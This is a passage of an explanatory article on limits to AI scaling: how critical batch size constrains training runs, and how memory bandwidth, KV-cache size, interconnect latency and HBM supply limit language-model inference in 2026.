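But enlarging the batch eventually stops helping. Each update follows the average gradient of the tokens in the batch. When the batch is small, this average is noisy. Doubling the batch makes it more accurate, so developers can take larger steps and need about half as many updates. Once the average is accurate enough, adding more tokens to the batch helps little. The critical batch size is roughly where this happens.

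In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) use a standard formula for the tradeoff. To reach a given performance with a batch of B tokens, a model needs (1 + B/B_crit) times the minimum amount of data, where B_crit is the critical batch size. At B_crit, it needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. Increasing the batch tenfold from there would cut the number of updates by only 45% but take 5.5 times as much data and therefore 5.5 times as much compute.

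How far training can scale depends on how quickly the critical batch size grows:

| Assumption | How batch size grows with compute T | Efficient limit for dense models on H100s, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's baseline | T^0.17 (the sixth root) | 2e28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | about T^0.24 | 3e30 |
| DeepSeek | T^0.33 | 3e33 |

Small differences in the exponent matter this much because they compound. A larger batch makes a larger run practical, and the larger run can use an even larger batch.

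The baseline comes from a theoretical argument. As a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect, so it takes more tokens to tell which way to change the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the error that further scaling could remove. Combined with the Chinchilla law, this implies that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute. For a run of 2e28 FLOP, their simulation uses a batch of about 27 million tokens.

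### What the measurements favor

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted how many updates each needed to reach the same performance. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a model needs 20% more data than at its most efficient batch size. It barely changed when they increased only the model size, but grew with roughly the 0.47 power of the number of tokens when they increased only the data. Extrapolating this to a run of 2e28 FLOP gives a batch of more than 100 million tokens, about four times Epoch's baseline.

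Bergsma and colleagues used a different dataset, a different training setup and a looser definition of critical batch size (twice the minimum data), yet they found nearly the same growth as Zhang and colleagues, roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Epoch's baseline corresponds to growth with only the cube root, so the two studies favor an efficient limit closer to 3e30 than to 2e28 FLOP. If I apply Zhang and colleagues' exponent to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency formula, the wall itself moves to around 2e33 FLOP.

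The evidence for DeepSeek's law is weaker. DeepSeek fitted the batch size that gives the best performance, not the largest one that is still efficient, and related it to compute. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best batch size depends on the amount of data instead. Schaipp's *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compares several estimates of how the best batch size grows with data. The exponents range from 0.38 to DeepSeek's 0.69, and Schaipp's own is 0.57. A limit of 3e33 FLOP therefore depends on the most optimistic of these estimates, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also consider it rather optimistic.

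Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size, the largest batch that doesn't noticeably hurt performance, changes during training. They continued training saved copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each. In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, they trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and slightly better performance.

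These results suggest that Epoch's baseline could be either too low or too high. The theory behind the baseline predicts the critical batch size from gradient noise, and Merrill and colleagues found that this method underestimates it by several orders of magnitude. But if the critical batch size stayed at 17 million tokens in much larger runs, the baseline's 27 million would be too high. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is consistent with square-root growth. Their test was also short, and a longer one might have given larger values.

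Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the standard formula fails during the constant phase. Larger batches eventually needed less data than smaller ones to reach good performance, and the best batch size kept rising. This supports continued growth, but the researchers used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have put small batches at a disadvantage.

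The best-supported view is that the critical batch size grows with about the square root of the data, but this is a long extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues' largest standard run used about 25 billion tokens, while a compute-optimal run of 2e28 FLOP would use 10,000 times as many. These studies also used Adam or its variant AdamW, the usual methods for turning gradients into updates, so they don't show how far newer optimizers such as Muon could raise the critical batch size. Methods that also use the curvature of the error might raise it a lot, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that such methods will ever be practical at this scale.

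### Shallower models, less data and looser synchronization

Developers could also raise both limits by using fewer, wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that depth grows with roughly the 0.27 power of model size, based on the models in the Chinchilla study. But the Chinchilla researchers never tested whether this was the best choice, so their results don't show how much performance a shallower model would lose.

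There are some hints that making models shallower could do only modest harm. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, though a model may still need those layers while it learns. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model fourfold, once by adding layers and once by widening them, and found the same critical batch size both times, so shallower models should be able to use batches just as large.

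Another option is to train on fewer tokens per parameter. The latency wall limits compute by limiting the number of updates, and so the number of tokens, which can reach about 9 quadrillion in the example above. With 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the model could have twice as many parameters and use twice as much compute. But it would perform worse than a balanced model trained with the same compute, so Epoch AI considers this solution unlikely. Developers often do the opposite and train smaller models on more data, because these are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the wall would fall tenfold, to about 2e30 FLOP.

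Finally, copies of a model could train separately for many updates and combine their weights only occasionally. This greatly reduces traffic between the copies, which is especially useful when they are in different data centers. It does little to reduce latency directly, because exchanging gradients adds only about two network delays per update, while the layers add hundreds. To push back the latency wall, the separate copies would have to learn as much together as a single model does with a much larger batch. But their weights diverge between exchanges, so combining them can give a worse model than keeping the copies synchronized.

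## Where do memory and interconnect limit AI in 2026?

Known training runs have not yet reached these limits. But memory bandwidth routinely limits inference (running a trained model to produce output), because a language model generates one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one.

During training and when processing a user's prompt, the chip has the whole text from the start, so it can read a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens. But when the model generates a response, it can't start on a token until it has produced the previous one.

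A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 70 GB of weights. An H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, so reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds per token, which limits one conversation to 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would therefore not make generation faster. Storing the weights at 4 bits would almost double the speed, but would usually make the model somewhat less accurate.

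### Many users can share the weights

Companies keep the arithmetic units busier by serving many users at once, so that all the conversations share each read of the weights. Adding users barely slows each conversation until the H100 reaches its break-even point of about 300 conversations. In principle, 300 people could each get nearly 48 tokens per second from the same chip, or about 14,000 tokens per second in total.

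In practice, each user's speed falls well before that. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from tests of NVIDIA's Rubin racks, published in November 2026 by the industry benchmarking group MLCommons.

| Requests served at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
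|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

Total output rose about 61-fold, but each user's speed fell to a fifth of its earlier level, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. Operators can use the same hardware to sell faster tokens or cheaper ones, and its measured performance varies greatly with that choice.

### Stored context fills the memory

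Each conversation needs its own KV cache, even when users share the model's weights. The cache holds a set of numbers from each layer for every token so far, which later tokens need in the attention step. It takes up memory, and the chip has to read the conversation's whole cache for each new token.

If the 70-billion-parameter model has the same shape as Meta's Llama 3 70B, each of its 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, which comes to about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so 10 GB is left after the weights. This holds about 61,000 tokens, or seven conversations of 8,000 tokens each, far fewer than the 300 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed but has 141 GB of memory, which leaves seven times as much room for conversations.

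AI agents make the problem worse because they work through long tasks by calling tools and rereading the results, which makes their contexts very long. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that such work now dominates inference traffic. Their benchmark replays real coding sessions. The median request in its first dataset had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*.

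For the example model, one such context takes up 23 GB, more than twice the space left on an H100. A server with eight H100s has room for 24 such contexts. To write one token for each agent, the server must read 70 GB of weights and almost 560 GB of stored context. This takes about 23 milliseconds, so each agent gets at most 43 tokens per second. With very short contexts, the server would need less than 3 milliseconds to write one token for each of the 24 agents.

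Operators can delete a context between requests, but then they have to process it again when the agent returns, which would take a single H100 at least 10 seconds for 142,000 tokens. They can also move contexts to cheaper storage. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs for eight hours per configuration. When they kept contexts only in HBM, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests whose answers began within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it probably chose a workload that suits its product. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above, which shows that with long contexts the amount of memory can matter as much as its speed.

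### Why more chips eventually stop helping

An operator who wants faster answers can spread the model over several chips, so that each reads only its share of the weights. Together, eight H100s read all 70 GB in 2.6 milliseconds. But the chips have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token in an 80-layer model. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, they add 1.6 milliseconds to each token.

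One conversation then gets about 240 tokens per second on eight chips and 520 on 64. Even with unlimited chips, it could not exceed 625, because each token still takes the 1.6 milliseconds of delay. The same kind of delay produces the latency wall in training. Exchanges also take longer when more chips take part, so beyond some number, each extra chip makes the model slower.

Ege Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out this tradeoff in more detail. Erdil's model includes arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. For each cost per token, it searches for the batch size and the division of work that give the fastest output. Epoch AI summarizes the main results:

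- Network latency is a critical bottleneck for fast inference.
- The speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large writes half as fast.
- Speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling it takes eight times the bandwidth.

Rubin's memory is 5.7 times as fast as the H100's, but by this last rule, that alone would make the maximum output speed only about 1.8 times as high.

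A simplified formula shows where such exponents can come from. Let the time per token be

W / kM + aL√k,

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, k is the number of chips, M is the memory bandwidth of each chip, L is the number of layers and a is a constant that sets the delay. The first term is the time spent reading weights, which shrinks as chips are added. The second is the time spent waiting for other chips. It grows with the square root of k, as it would if messages had to cross a square grid of chips.

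The total is smallest when waiting takes twice as long as reading. At that point, the time per token is proportional to

(aL)^(2/3) × (W/M)^(1/3).

Speed therefore grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. If the number of layers grows with about the fourth root of model size, speed is also inversely proportional to the square root of model size. Under these assumptions, doubling memory bandwidth makes the model 26% faster, while halving the delays makes it 59% faster. A company that wants the fastest possible answers therefore gains more from shorter delays than from faster memory. Memory bandwidth matters more to a company that wants cheap tokens and uses fewer chips per model.

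Pipeline parallelism doesn't increase speed, since each token still has to pass through all the layers in order. Epoch AI concludes in its summary that the only practical reason to use it instead of running separate copies of the model is to fit a large model into memory.

Speculative decoding helps by having a small model quickly guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses at once, so it reads its weights once for several tokens, and it keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects. According to Epoch AI, this can double the speed of a large model without raising costs or making its output worse. The speedup comes from using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

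### Rating chips for inference

All this makes FLOP/s a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the index. Li models how much of the same agentic workload each chip can handle and expresses the result relative to the GB300, a late version of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

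Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. It also reports that GB300s in a rack of 72, all connected by NVLink, have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in servers of eight. The two chips use the same generation of silicon and barely differ, so the second comparison comes close to isolating the effect of interconnect.

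The GB300's larger, faster memory helps explain how it can do 25 times the work of an H100 with only 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter. An eight-H100 server has only 640 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two servers. Once it is loaded, the 16 H100s have about 30 GB each left for users' contexts. In a rack of 72 GB300s with 288 GB each, about 277 GB per GPU is left, nine times as much. The GB300s also read memory more than twice as fast.

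The two H100 servers also have to communicate over a slower network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, and spreading its experts across many GPUs requires hundreds of exchanges per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. Blackwell's NVLink sends 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction, while the network links in SemiAnalysis' comparison send 50 GB/s. The chips can keep computing during most of these exchanges inside a rack, but over the network the same exchanges take 18 times as long and delay the next layer.

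NVIDIA reports an even larger difference in AA-AgentPerf, a separate benchmark of how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. GB300 racks handled 57.5 agents per GPU, about 41 times as many as the H200's 1.4, even though the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100. Per megawatt, the difference was about 24-fold. NVIDIA has an interest in making its older chips look obsolete, but the result makes Li's factor of 25 more believable.

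The Index's ratings are modeled and depend on the workload. With the 70 GB model, eight H100s would each have 71 GB left for contexts, so the GB300's advantage in free memory would shrink from ninefold to fourfold. Companies that serve small models or short chats can expect a smaller gap than 25-fold. The Index also doesn't measure how fast each chip trains models.

Comparing capacity per chip also ignores price. Faisal reports that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in preview results from the AgentX benchmark, so a buyer might reasonably prefer Trainium3 despite its lower capacity.

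On November 18, Epoch AI combined the Index with its estimates of chip sales. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 77% more agentic work than a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that companies bought more chips with large memories and large NVLink groups, features that FLOP/s figures don't measure. Easier tasks can't explain the difference, because the workload stayed the same.

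This may still not be enough to meet demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an informal Epoch AI newsletter piece, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Total bandwidth has grown much faster than bandwidth per chip

The AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s by the end of 2025, equivalent to 21 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. NVIDIA reports its H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch estimated the mix from public statements about production and shipments. Varying its assumptions about which versions of other chips sold gives a range of 68 to 75 million TB/s.

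This total grows 4.1-fold a year, much faster than the per-chip growth in Epoch's 2023 study, mostly because companies are buying more chips. A company with ten times as many H100s has ten times the bandwidth and ten times the arithmetic speed, but each chip waits for data just as long as before. In theory, 70 million TB/s is enough to read the 70 GB model a billion times per second, but a conversation on a single H100 still gets no more than 48 tokens per second.

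Epoch AI also estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which seems to mean that bandwidth has been catching up with arithmetic by about 24% a year. But the comparison is shaky, because both estimates cover the major chip designers, and NVIDIA, which accounts for over 60% of the computing capacity, mostly moved in the opposite direction with its main chips. At 16 bits, the H100 and Blackwell both do about twice as much arithmetic per byte as the A100. The H200 offset some of this, but probably not enough to reverse it.

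The discrepancy could arise because the estimates cover different periods. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The bandwidth estimate stops at the end of 2025, so a computing estimate that runs into 2026 would include more of the slower growth. Both totals have grown several-fold a year, but the two rates are not comparable enough to show which grew faster.

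### Memory is also in short supply

AI companies could serve more users by buying more memory, even if memory never got faster. But high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Chip designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025.

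AI chips used more than 90% of all HBM made in 2025, so their designers can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. Memory makers have to produce more, either in new factories or by switching production from ordinary DRAM. Switching is quicker but leaves less DRAM for everyone else, since a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, by Micron's estimate. In late 2025, SK hynix and Micron, two of the three main HBM makers, said customers had already committed to buying all of the companies' 2026 HBM output.

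Chip production has grown despite the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. TPUs also use HBM, so Google's suppliers must have found enough of it, though perhaps this left less for other buyers.

A shortage of HBM and a limit on its speed have different effects. If memory makers doubled their output of today's HBM, companies could build more chips and serve more users, but each chip would still read its weights at the same speed. If they instead doubled the speed of each stack without making more, the example conversation could go from 48 to 96 tokens per second. New factories can relieve the shortage within a few years, but raising the speed is harder because it requires fitting more or faster connections along the edge of the processor.

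The two problems can overlap, because the fastest memory is usually the hardest to make. When only some stacks are fast enough, a chip designer can accept fewer stacks or lower the speed requirement. That might be why NVIDIA lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth in the fall of 2026, but the new specifications alone aren't enough to confirm it.
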